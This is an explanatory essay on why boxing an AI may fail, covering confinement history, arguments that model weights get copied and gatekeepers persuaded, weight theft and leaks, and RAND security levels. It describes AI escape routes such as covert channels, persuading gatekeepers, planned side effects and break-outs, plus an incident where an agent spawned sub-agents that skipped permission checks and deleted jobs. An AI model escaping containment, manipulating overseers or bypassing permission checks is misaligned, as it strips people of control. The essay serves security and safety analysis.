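# Why boxing an AI may fail: copied model weights and persuaded gatekeepers

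## What boxing an AI means and why it is expected to fail

Boxing an AI, also called containment or confinement, means restricting it so that it affects the world only through channels that people control. Computer scientists were working on a version of this problem in the early 1970s, long before any AI was capable enough to need confining. Since then, the best-known writers on the subject have doubted that a box could hold a very capable system for long. Much of that doubt rests on the claims that people can copy the system and take it elsewhere, and that the system can persuade someone to let it out.

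Suppose a company wants to test what its new language model can do before customers use it. The company runs the model on a few machines in a locked room with no network connection. A single terminal links the room to the rest of the building. An engineer uses the terminal to type questions and read the model's replies, and could also plug in a network cable. The machines, the room and the terminal make up the box. The engineer is the gatekeeper, a person with the power to release the system or widen its access.

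Designers can make an AI's physical confinement as strict as they like. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) describes a Faraday cage (an enclosure that blocks radio signals) inside a concrete bunker, surrounded by explosives that a gatekeeper could set off if willing. Armstrong prefers crude barriers to clever ones because a very intelligent system might hack an electronic lock but, without limbs, could not break through a wall.

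The model on those machines consists of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well, and the code that runs them. The weights are stored like any other file, so they can be copied. In an escape by copy, a copy of the weights runs on computers the developer does not control, while the original may go on answering questions in its locked room. In an escape by access, the weights stay where they are, but the system gains a way to act on the outside world, perhaps because the engineer has plugged in the cable or opened an email account for it. People can sometimes undo an escape by access by unplugging the cable, but that does not stop a copy running on a stranger's computer.

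### From Lampson to Bostrom

The confinement problem originally concerned ordinary software rather than AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to its owner. Blocking obvious routes, such as writing to a file or sending a message, leaves subtler ones. The program could encode information in the bill for its services, which its owner must receive. It could also vary its ratio of computing to input and output, so that another program on the same machine could read the pattern from the system's performance. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, because the service needs it for ordinary business, and the performance pattern a covert channel, because it wasn't meant to carry information. Forbidding the program to call any other program would guarantee confinement,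 but Lampson judged this "quite impractical". For customers who can tolerate some leakage, he suggested the less demanding option of limiting how much information covert channels can carry.

*The AI containment problem* (Roman Yampolskiy, 2022) traces the confinement of AI back to Lampson's 1973 note and adds another covert channel, in which a system that controls its processor's cooling fan could use it to send Morse code. In Lampson's case, the leaking program's owner was outside and already looking for the message, whereas a boxed AI may start with nobody outside to help it. Its legitimate channel leads to the gatekeeper, whose job is to keep it in, so much depends on whether text alone can persuade that person to help it.

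Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He was replying to Eric Drexler, a theorist of nanotechnology, who had argued that people could hold superhuman systems under rules or physical confinement and then examine and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only limited data access to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. Within some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to bring freedom. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute outside, and a master who takes an hour to reply gives the prisoner more than a century to prepare the next message.

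The thought experiment depends heavily on the prisoner's speed of thought. But in the same essay, Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. Time to think is also of limited use to a prisoner who knows nothing about the masters. The thought experiment works best for a system that already has a lot of information about people, such as a model trained on human writing.

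In a talk that *the leakproof singularity* (2009) reports, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed creating AI slowly, inside simulated worlds with no external input and no built-in way out. People would watch the simulation but hide their reactions from the systems inside, which could use those reactions to argue their way out.

By 2010 Chalmers had conceded that a perfectly sealed box was unattainable. A box that lets nothing out is useless because its owners learn nothing from it. Once they look inside, what they see can influence them, and they are able to open the box. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world almost certainly would. He still recommended virtual worlds for early and weaker systems, which people could observe for a while before giving them any control.

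In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separates capability control, which limits what a system can do, from motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. Boxing is a form of capability control. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) stresses in its account of the scheme that developers would have to put such controls in place before a system became superintelligent, because afterwards they might be unable to constrain it. According to *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, Reason's review of the book, Bostrom expects the box to fail because human beings "are not secure systems".

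In a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom said that a box might make the job "a little bit easier". But human hackers find bugs in secure software all the time, so Bostrom argued that nobody should be confident a superintelligent system couldn't. Unplugging the network cable doesn't guarantee containment either, because hackers routinely get across such gaps by social engineering, or tricking people into giving up access. Bostrom told the audience that an employee somewhere was at that moment giving account details to someone who claimed to be from the IT department. Bostrom's answer was to build a system that shares human values and therefore stays safe even after it escapes. On this view, a box can supplement alignment, the work of giving AI systems goals that people would endorse, but cannot replace it.

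### The copying argument

The argument from copying has four premises:

1. A language model is a file.
2. Some people can reach the file.
3. Some of those people have reason to take it or publish it.
4. Nobody can recall a copy.

Given enough time, a copy of the model will probably run outside the developer's control. This doesn't depend on how capable the model is or what goals it has, if any, because the motive comes from whoever steals or publishes the weights, and the model doesn't have to do anything.

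The conclusion is about probability, and small risks add up. Suppose a hundred people have access to the weights and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them each year, independently of the others. Over five years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percent. With ten people, it is about 5 percent. These inputs are invented, and real risks are not independent (one bad manager can make a whole team resentful), but the calculation shows why limiting access helps a developer so much. Choosing those people well also helps, though neither measure can contain a copy that has already leaked.

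### The persuasion argument

The argument from persuasion has three:

1. The system must communicate with someone to be useful.
2. Someone has the power to release it.
3. A capable enough system can find words that move that person to do so.

A capable enough system can therefore persuade someone to let it out. To counter this, a developer can restrict how the system communicates. The usual proposal is an oracle, a boxed AI that only answers questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom found in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) that even this narrow approach raises considerable challenges.

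A developer might also try to remove the gatekeeper's power by building a box that nobody can open. This helps less than it seems to, because people can still act on what the system writes. In one example from Bostrom's talk, the system stays in the box but provides a blueprint for an attractive technology, and people build it without noticing a side effect that the system planned. Vinge's "helpful advice" works the same way, so "release" in the second premise has to include anything the gatekeeper does on the system's behalf.

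The argument depends mostly on the claim about persuasion, which is the hardest of the three to check. The best-known evidence for it is a role-play that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, ran in 2002, although a human played the AI. Armstrong adds that a gatekeeper's kindness is no protection, because an advanced system could offer an end to poverty, war and disease.

The three premises also don't show that a system able to talk its way out would try to. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) address this in *The AGI Containment Problem* for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They argue that some natural ways of giving such a system goals also give it incentives to tamper with its test environment, copy itself onto the internet or win over its operators. Plenty of systems might never try to escape, but developers often box a system because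 they do not yet know which kind they have.

### Why the two are worse together

Persuasion alone might win an AI only a short escape. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, quotes the reviewer Brian Clegg, who thought that Bostrom had paid too little attention to simply pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies the AI. That could well work against an AI that has gained outside access but still runs on its original hardware, provided that people notice in time, but it does not work against a copy in another country on a different grid.

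Someone must have a motive to copy the weights, and a persuasive AI can provide one. It only has to persuade one person with access, not the company's board or its average employee. If that person regrets it the next morning, the copy will already be outside the company's control.

So how access is arranged matters as much as the character of the people who have it. If two gatekeepers must agree before anyone opens a channel, the system has to persuade both, but if twenty engineers can each copy the weights without asking anyone, it only has to persuade the one who is easiest to persuade.

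Neither argument covers a third route, the technical break-out, in which the system finds a flaw in the software or hardware that holds it and leaves without anybody's help. Bostrom's talk gives an exotic example, in which the system manipulates its own circuitry to produce radio waves. A plainer case came in 2026, when several AI agents gained access to the internet during the OpenAI agent cyberattacks. Better engineering can make break-outs less likely. Armstrong thought that a well-designed physical box would leave social engineering as the only way out. In that case the persuasion argument would still hold, and so would the copying argument as long as anyone could reach the weights file.

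### Hopeless, useful or moot

The main positions on boxing conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different systems and questions. One position is that boxing is hopeless against superhuman systems. In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrián and colleagues (2021) argue for this using computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute.

Some writers see a box as a useful layer of protection that buys time. Yampolskiy considers secure long-term confinement unlikely but hopes that a good protocol will give researchers "a little more time" to find a lasting solution. *Option control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case for limiting what a superintelligent system is able to do, even if people must also control what it is motivated to do. Armstrong favors boxes for a more political reason. Libertarians, communists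 and religious groups would each build different values into an AI that acts freely in the world, but they could all agree that a safe boxed AI should stay in its box and answer questions accurately.

The remaining position is that the debate is moot because developers do not box their models. A boxed model earns little and helps few people, so companies connect their models to customers and the internet. Vinge expected competition to undermine safety rules built into a machine. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than unrestricted rivals, and that people would develop the rivals. *Superintelligence 13* applies similar reasoning to boxes. A developer who confines a powerful system can still lose out once somebody less careful runs an unconfined one.

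## A language model is a file that can be copied

The copying argument starts from the premise that a language model is a file. More precisely, a large model is usually several dozen files, which do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an example anyone can inspect. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot released the weights in early November 2026. Because anyone can download them, K3.1 Pro is called an open-weight model, and it was among the strongest of these in late 2026.

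Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro by further training an earlier model, Kimi K3, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The extra training changed the model's numbers but not how many there are, so measurements of K3's size and hardware needs also apply to K3.1 Pro.

### What is on disk

The download has four parts, of which the weights are by far the largest. In *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centers, Thiergart (2025) describes the weights as "massive matrices", or grids of numbers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model's download page, offers them in a common format called safetensors. Each safetensors file starts with a short list of the names and dimensions of its grids, followed by the numbers themselves, and contains no program.

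A description of the architecture explains how the grids fit together. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers, which process the text one after another, and 896 "experts", which are blocks of weights. The model uses only 16 of these experts for any given piece of text. The tokenizer is a table used to split text into tokens (often a word or part of a word) and give each one a number. K3's table has about 160,000 entries.

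The last part is ordinary code. It turns a question into token numbers, runs them through the model's layers, and gets a score for every token that could come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Much of this code is in free libraries that work with many models, and Moonshot's instructions load K3.1 Pro with one of them in two lines of Python.

### How large the file is

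The size of the weights is easy to estimate:

size = parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one of the learned numbers. Developers commonly store each one in two bytes, one byte or half a byte, with fewer bytes giving less precision. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A 1 gigabit-per-second link carries an eighth of a gigabyte each second, so it transfers the file in about 2.2 hours. At half a byte per parameter, the file is 500 gigabytes and the transfer takes a little over an hour.

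| Bytes per parameter | 1 trillion parameters | Time at 1 gigabit per second | 2.8 trillion parameters (K3) | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 5.6 TB | 12.4 hours |
| 1 | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 2.8 TB | 6.2 hours |
| 0.5 | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 1.4 TB | 3.1 hours |

Moonshot stores most of K3 at half a byte per parameter, so the formula predicts 1.4 terabytes. Runpod, a company that rents out computing, counted 1,560.94 gigabytes in the 96 published files. The files are larger than predicted because everything except the experts takes two bytes per parameter, and the half-byte numbers need extra scaling factors to be readable. K3.1 Pro is the same size, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from Spheron, another rental company.

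Downloading 1.56 terabytes takes about three and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second. Data centers have faster connections, and Runpod tells its customers to expect the download to take 20 to 60 minutes.

### What a copy needs to run

Storing the file is much easier than running it. The chips that run a model, called accelerators, have to keep all the weights in their own fast memory. K3 uses only 16 experts at a time, but it may need any of the others for the next token, so none can be left on the drive.

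The full K3 model is too large to run on an ordinary laptop. It "can barely fit" in a single machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement from the developers of vLLM, a popular free program for running models. Eight B300s have 2,304 gigabytes of memory in total. Eight of the slightly older B200s have 1,536 gigabytes, about 25 too few, so running K3 on B200s takes sixteen. Hyperstack, another rental company, ran K3 on 32 even older H100s for $64 an hour.

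Renting the eight B300s from Runpod cost $71.92 an hour. Spheron listed them at $53.92 on November 12, 2026, on terms that let the provider take the machine back without notice. Both are the sellers' own prices and may be high. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* uses modeled rental prices of $2.26 to $3.00 per chip per hour, or $18 to $24 for eight.

Even at Runpod's price, renting such a machine costs about $1,700 a day, or about $630,000 a year. When Spheron tested K3.1 Pro on one, the model answered 64 requests at once and wrote about 2,000 tokens a second in total, or very roughly 1,500 English words.

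Training costs far more. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for its released models. That sum would rent Runpod's eight chips for nearly 800 years. OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development that year was roughly $5 billion, most of which went on experiments and other preparation.

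There is no official figure for K3 to compare with these. Lv (2025) reported in *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* that Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, called the cost of an earlier Kimi model hard to quantify "because a major part is research and experiments". Someone who copies the weights avoids that cost too, since the file already contains whatever the experiments helped to produce.

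Comparing the number of chips needed to train and to run a model avoids the problem of prices. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as K3. Its developers budgeted 512 B200s over around 70 days for the main part of its training. Sixteen B200s are enough to run the much larger K3.

### What a thief does not get

Someone who steals only the weights lacks the developer's software for running them, which could be a serious obstacle if the model is unusual. To support K3, vLLM's developers had to redesign how their program manages memory and write new low-level code for the chips, even though they knew the architecture and Moonshot had published some of the code they needed. A thief with a secret model would have neither, although the names and dimensions in the files would give an experienced engineer a good deal to work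 from.

The tools around a model are easier to replace. Companies sell their models with agent software, which lets a model edit files, run commands and work through long tasks. Moonshot AI recommends its own agent software, Kimi Code, for K3, but reports that K3 scored 72.9 on its in-house coding test with Kimi Code and 73.7 with Claude Code, a competing product from Anthropic. On that test, a thief would have lost nothing by using another company's agent software.

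The thief also leaves behind some of the safeguards that limit what a deployed model will do. Refusals come mostly from training and are part of the weights, but filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, where staff can also suspend a customer's account. In the same coding test of 80 tasks, some of them on cybersecurity, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task and a fallback took over on 13 others. A stolen copy of the model wouldn't include the fallback.

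Customers' conversations are generally not in the file either, because a model's weights don't change while people talk to it. Anyone who builds a chat program on K3 has to send the earlier messages back with every new one, because the model doesn't store them. A company keeps its users' conversations in databases, which a thief would have to steal separately. The exception is text that the developer used for training, some of which a model may be able to repeat.

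Finally, a stolen copy gets no updates from the developer. Moonshot released K3's weights in late July and those of its improved successor about three months later. An old model loses commercial value fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. A thief hoping to sell access to last year's model would therefore face much cheaper competition. But the model could still do everything it could on the day of the theft, which matters more if the worry is misuse.

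### Why a release is irreversible

Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, 2026. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven companies were offering the model that same day through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Other people have since published altered versions, such as *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, which stores the weights in less space. All of these copies would keep working if Moonshot took down its download page.

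Moonshot has some legal control over K3. Under the license, a business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot can enforce this against a large company, but it can do very little about an anonymous person who has a copy of the model.

Technical controls don't help much either. A developer could write software that checks with a central server before it runs, as some commercial programs do, but the check would be in the code, and anyone who has the weights can run them with different code.

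After a theft, the developer would have no reliable way of knowing that it had recovered every copy of the file, because copying a file leaves no mark on it. A thief, unlike someone who publishes the file, may prefer to keep it private, so the escape could in principle be over if the police seized the only stolen drive within a day. Even then, the developer would have to plan as though another copy existed.

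### Removing the safeguards

A copied model still has its safety fine-tuning, the later training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests, but that training can't be relied on once someone else has the weights. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on securing AI data centers, told an audience in 2025 that whoever steals the weights can remove the fine-tuning.

That was a practitioner's statement in a talk, not an experimental result, but the reasoning behind it is strong. A model's refusals come from the same numbers as the rest of its behavior, not from a separate lock on the file, and further training changes those numbers. Moonshot did this to its own model on a large scale when it turned K3 into K3.1 Pro by training it in hundreds of areas of work. The same kind of process can weaken a behavior that earlier training put in.

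Customers normally don't have the model's file. They send questions to a service, so the company that runs it decides whether they may train the model further. On Runpod, customers who use the shared K3 service can't fine-tune the model, but those who rent a machine and load their own copy can.

A developer can make a model's safeguards harder to remove by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released K3.1 Pro's weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Anyone who wants that knowledge back has to teach it to the model, which takes more work than getting the model to stop refusing. But the developer can only do this before the file gets out.

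### Are the largest models too big to steal?

K3 shows that a very capable model can fit on a portable drive. The leading closed models could be bigger, though their developers rarely publish the sizes, and one objection to the copying argument is that the most advanced models are too large to move or run without anyone noticing. A model ten times as large as K3, at 15.6 terabytes, would take about 35 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second, which is inconvenient but feasible.

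The objection is stronger when the developer controls the connection. A service that mostly sends out text needs little outgoing capacity per customer, so a transfer of several terabytes ought to stand out. The developer can also cap the rate at which data leaves the machines holding the weights. At 10 megabits per second, K3 would take two weeks to transfer and the model ten times its size almost five months, and somebody might well notice in that time.

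Compression makes a cap on network traffic less effective against theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, January 2026) found, mainly through tests on small models, that attackers could shrink weights far more than is usual, which would shorten a theft from months to days. A cap also doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights onto a plugged-in drive.

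Running the copy is easier to hide. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 1.5 million of Nvidia's GB300 chips at the end of 2025, plus 1.9 million of the older GB200s. According to the hardware list in SGLang's *Kimi K3*, eight GB300s are enough to run K3, or about one in every 190,000 of the GB300s. Renting them isn't suspicious in itself, because many customers legally rent the same machines to run open-weight models. A rental company that doesn't look inside its customers' machines would have trouble telling a stolen model from a published one.

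A model's size limits what a thief can do openly. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for serving K3 to large numbers of people, and a business on that scale has to make itself known to customers. Size is therefore a fairly strong obstacle for a thief who wants to open a rival chatbot company, but a much weaker one for a small group that wants to use the model privately or a government with its own data centers.

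### One model, many copies

People tend to picture an escape as a prisoner leaving a cell. The guards can tell that the prisoner is missing, and they have one person to look for. The same is true of Ava, the robot in the film *Ex Machina*, because she has a single body. A mind that depends on a particular brain or machine can be in only one place, and destroying that brain or machine ends it.

A language model isn't tied to a particular machine. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the developer won't find anything missing. Ten machines with the same file can run ten copies of the model at once, and each can hold dozens of separate conversations. The copies start out identical, but their owners can train them differently. The copies don't need to be in contact. One could be answering questions in Singapore while another sits unused on a drive in Toronto.

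To undo an escape by copying, a developer would have to find and delete every copy, because anyone who still had one could make more. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 copies and investigators have a 90 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Their chance of finding all 20 would be 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. In a real search the chances would not be independent, since investigators would often find several copies through the same lead.

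## Theft and leaks: how people could take the weights out

The copying argument also assumes that some people who can reach the weights have reason to take or publish them. One leading model has certainly leaked, and arguably a second has. In both cases the most likely source was someone who was allowed to have the file. Security specialists worry more about spies, and by Anthropic's own account, no leading AI company can yet reliably keep them out.

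### Who can reach the file

The developer gives the weights to some people outside the company, who may be academics, early customers or business partners. They can leak the weights without breaking into anything, and their motive can be as slight as wanting to share an interesting model with friends.

Employees could also steal the weights, because the researchers who train a model and the engineers who keep it running need access to them, or to the systems that hold them, to do their jobs. They might copy the file for money, out of anger at the company, under threat from a foreign government, or out of sympathy for the model. Some may apply for the job already planning the theft. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported that Anthropic told investors before its November 2026 stock market listing that applicants with false identities had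 already targeted it. Anthropic also warned that competitors and state-backed groups could pressure people after they join.

AI companies rent much of their computing, so other companies' staff also work near the weights. Anthropic's Claude models run on services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own. A technician in one of those data centers could have any of the same motives as Anthropic's own staff. The cloud providers may also have a motive, since all three develop their own AI models.

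Criminals start with no access, so they have to exploit a software flaw, use a stolen password or trick an employee. Once they have the weights, they could demand a ransom for them, sell them, or use the model for fraud and hacking without anyone monitoring what they do with it.

Intelligence services can do everything criminals can, and can also work through the other groups by bribing an engineer, planting a job applicant or breaking into a supplier. Their governments may want a rival's best model for military work, or just to avoid the cost of training their own. Constantin, drawing on a Financial Times investigation, described how companies are responding. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta's superintelligence team has a building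 that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

### The LLaMA leak of March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on February 24, 2023. The largest had 65 billion parameters and was among the most capable models of its time. Researchers had to apply for access to the weights, and Meta decided case by case who could download them.

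On March 3, a week after the announcement, someone posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan. People who download a file by torrent also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. At two bytes per parameter, the four models came to about 235 gigabytes. Downloading that much takes a little over five hours at 100 megabits per second, an ordinary home internet speed.

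Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted the weights or tools for downloading them. The requests got some pages removed, but the torrent kept circulating. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published free software that could run the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop.

LLaMA was weak by the standards of 2026, and no known catastrophe followed its leak. But Meta had screened applicants and set conditions on what they could do with the weights, which is roughly what a cautious developer would do to share a model only with researchers. These precautions work only if every approved applicant keeps the file private, which becomes less likely as a company approves more applicants.

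### Leaks and thefts since LLaMA

RAND (2024), a research organization with long ties to US national security policy, counted one known case, "and arguably two", of a leading model leaking irreversibly. The second case, involving the French company Mistral, also came through someone the developer had trusted with the file. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model.

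As of early December 2026, no one is publicly known to have broken into a leading developer and stolen the weights of a closed model. People have used such models without authorization, which is less serious. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, describes one example. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors never reached the weights, so they could not run the models after Anthropic cut off the key.

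The lack of a known theft is only modest evidence that none has happened. A spy agency has good reason to keep quiet about what it steals. According to RAND, most long-running intrusions by skilled attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A criminal group selling access to a stolen model would probably have attracted attention by now, because it would need customers, but a government using one privately might have gone unnoticed.

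### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study offers a public scale for how well a developer protects its weights, and from whom. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They listed 38 ways of getting at weights and grouped them into nine kinds. Four of these are familiar forms of hacking, such as running unauthorized code or using stolen passwords. The rest are:

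- attacks specific to AI systems
- eavesdropping and reaching into isolated networks
- physical entry
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job

RAND found real-world examples of the vast majority of these methods. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

The researchers also sorted attackers into five classes, based on their resources, and defined a security level (SL) for each.

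| Level | Attackers it should stop | Upper limit of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

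To decide which defenses each security level needs, RAND asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against a company with only basic security. Scores ran from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). A defense against a method belongs at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for amateurs, professionals and criminals but higher for state services, so a developer aiming only for security level 3 (SL3) doesn't need to defend against them.

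These scores are expert judgments. The experts largely agreed about less capable attackers and generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but they differed a lot about states and about methods outside ordinary hacking, such as physical break-ins and recruiting spies. RAND warned that its scores may be too low because most of what states do is missing from the public record.

### What SL5 would require

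A developer at SL5 has to assume that a powerful state will spend years trying to get its weights. For this level, RAND proposes training and studying models on completely isolated networks, and physically limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. It also proposes new hardware that would let people put questions to a model without being able to copy it. In 2024 RAND did not think SL5 was achievable yet, and it expected developers to need help from national security agencies to get there.

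Working this way would be slow. A researcher could no longer try an idea on the latest model from a laptop at home, and might have to travel to a secure site and wait for a colleague's approval. Engineers would have to inspect every software update before carrying it into the isolated network. The company could not rent extra chips from whichever provider had some free, and new employees would need long background checks before starting useful work.

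Selling a model makes it even harder to isolate. RAND assumed that customers need constant online access, which limits how far a developer can cut the model off. A company could keep its research models at SL5 and sell only older ones, but it would give up revenue while competitors sold their best models.

Companies accept some delay for security. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was prepared to extend the delay if safety and security progress fell short by January. Six weeks is a long time in a fast-moving industry, but rebuilding a company's research around isolated networks would take much longer.

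### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) said that two people familiar with the matter had placed both companies at or just below SL3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) put them below it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times report.

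Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the exact rating. An outsider may miss both secret defenses and weaknesses, so the true level could be higher or lower. But the objection matters little for the main finding, because Anthropic has itself written that it can't stop the most capable attackers.

The company has its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL), which is separate from RAND's despite the similar numbers. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic explained that ASL-3 should protect weights against most attackers, including criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It put three groups out of scope:

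- state programs that specifically target Anthropic
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources
- "sophisticated insiders"

The August edition still excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from its scope. In it, Anthropic said that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the standard of stopping them.

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as any insider, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. These people are best placed to copy the weights. Reducing insider risk is a key goal of SL3 in RAND's framework, so it is hard to see how a company could fully meet SL3 while leaving this group out of scope.

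Anthropic has some protection against theft and leaks. Its February list of ten security controls includes approval by a second employee for access to the weights, limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems, and a block on storing weights outside approved cloud locations. In August, according to a blogger's commentary, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. It may have good reason to hide the caveats from attackers, but without them outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

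An incident in the August document shows how easily activity can go unnoticed. An employee whose AI use was not being logged by Anthropic gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. If an agent or employee had copied a file instead, nothing would have disappeared, although the limits on outgoing data might still have caught the transfer.

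### Are cloud staff insiders?

In 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, committed the company to protecting its model weights against corporate espionage teams but not against sophisticated insiders. The policy was unclear about which group a cloud provider's staff belonged to. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its commitment.

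*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) argues that Claude's weights are probably in many data centers run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because all three offer Claude in many regions. A senior executive at one of these companies could order its espionage team, if it has one, to take the weights. The team could alter the access logs and spend as long as it needed with the machines. Protecting a computer's memory from someone with unlimited physical access is extremely difficult, so Habryka expected a competent team to succeed.

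Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the scenario was out of scope because the policy excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders could include people at a partner company. He also doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft.

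Habryka thought this used the word too broadly. He had expected "sophisticated insiders" to mean about 50 to 100 people, and estimated that Karnofsky's reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000. If each person's chance of stealing the weights is small and about equal, the larger group poses roughly thirty times the risk.

Karnofsky then said he had meant only people with authorized access to the weights, and he didn't think thousands of people at partner companies had it. He wasn't sure why the policy referred to access to "systems" instead. This narrower reading creates a different problem. A data center manager who can reach the machines but isn't authorized to access the weights doesn't count as a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic has promised to protect the weights from that manager. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to extract the weights, but wasn't confident.

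Habryka has the better case on the wording. Most readers would take a company's insiders to be its own staff and contractors, and a company that means to include its suppliers' executives should say so. The two sides are closer on the danger itself than they appear. Habryka estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three cloud companies would consider attempting theft worth the risk within a year, and did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless. His main complaint was that the wording of a safety policy should match what the company means.

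Anthropic has revised the policy several times since and lists version 3.4 as taking effect in July 2026. But the definition in its February 2026 Risk Report still referred to access to "systems that process model weights", the phrase that had caused the confusion.

### Could companies guard weights like state secrets?

A developer could borrow methods that governments have used to keep some secrets for decades. It could keep fewer copies of the weights, authorize fewer people, require two of them to approve any access, and build protection into the hardware. RAND saw good reasons to think these methods could work better for weights than for other parts of an AI system. An engineer can memorize a model's design but not terabytes of numbers. Most people who use a model never need to read its weights, so a developer can give them an interface that returns only answers.

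Keeping fewer copies is probably the most useful of these measures, because it leaves fewer machines to defend and fewer people near them. It is also the hardest to combine with selling a model around the world. Restricting who may use a model does not have the same effect. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 by invitation only because of its hacking ability, but the widely available Fable 5 had the same weights with different filters. A thief who took Fable 5's weights from any data center would also have Mythos 5's.

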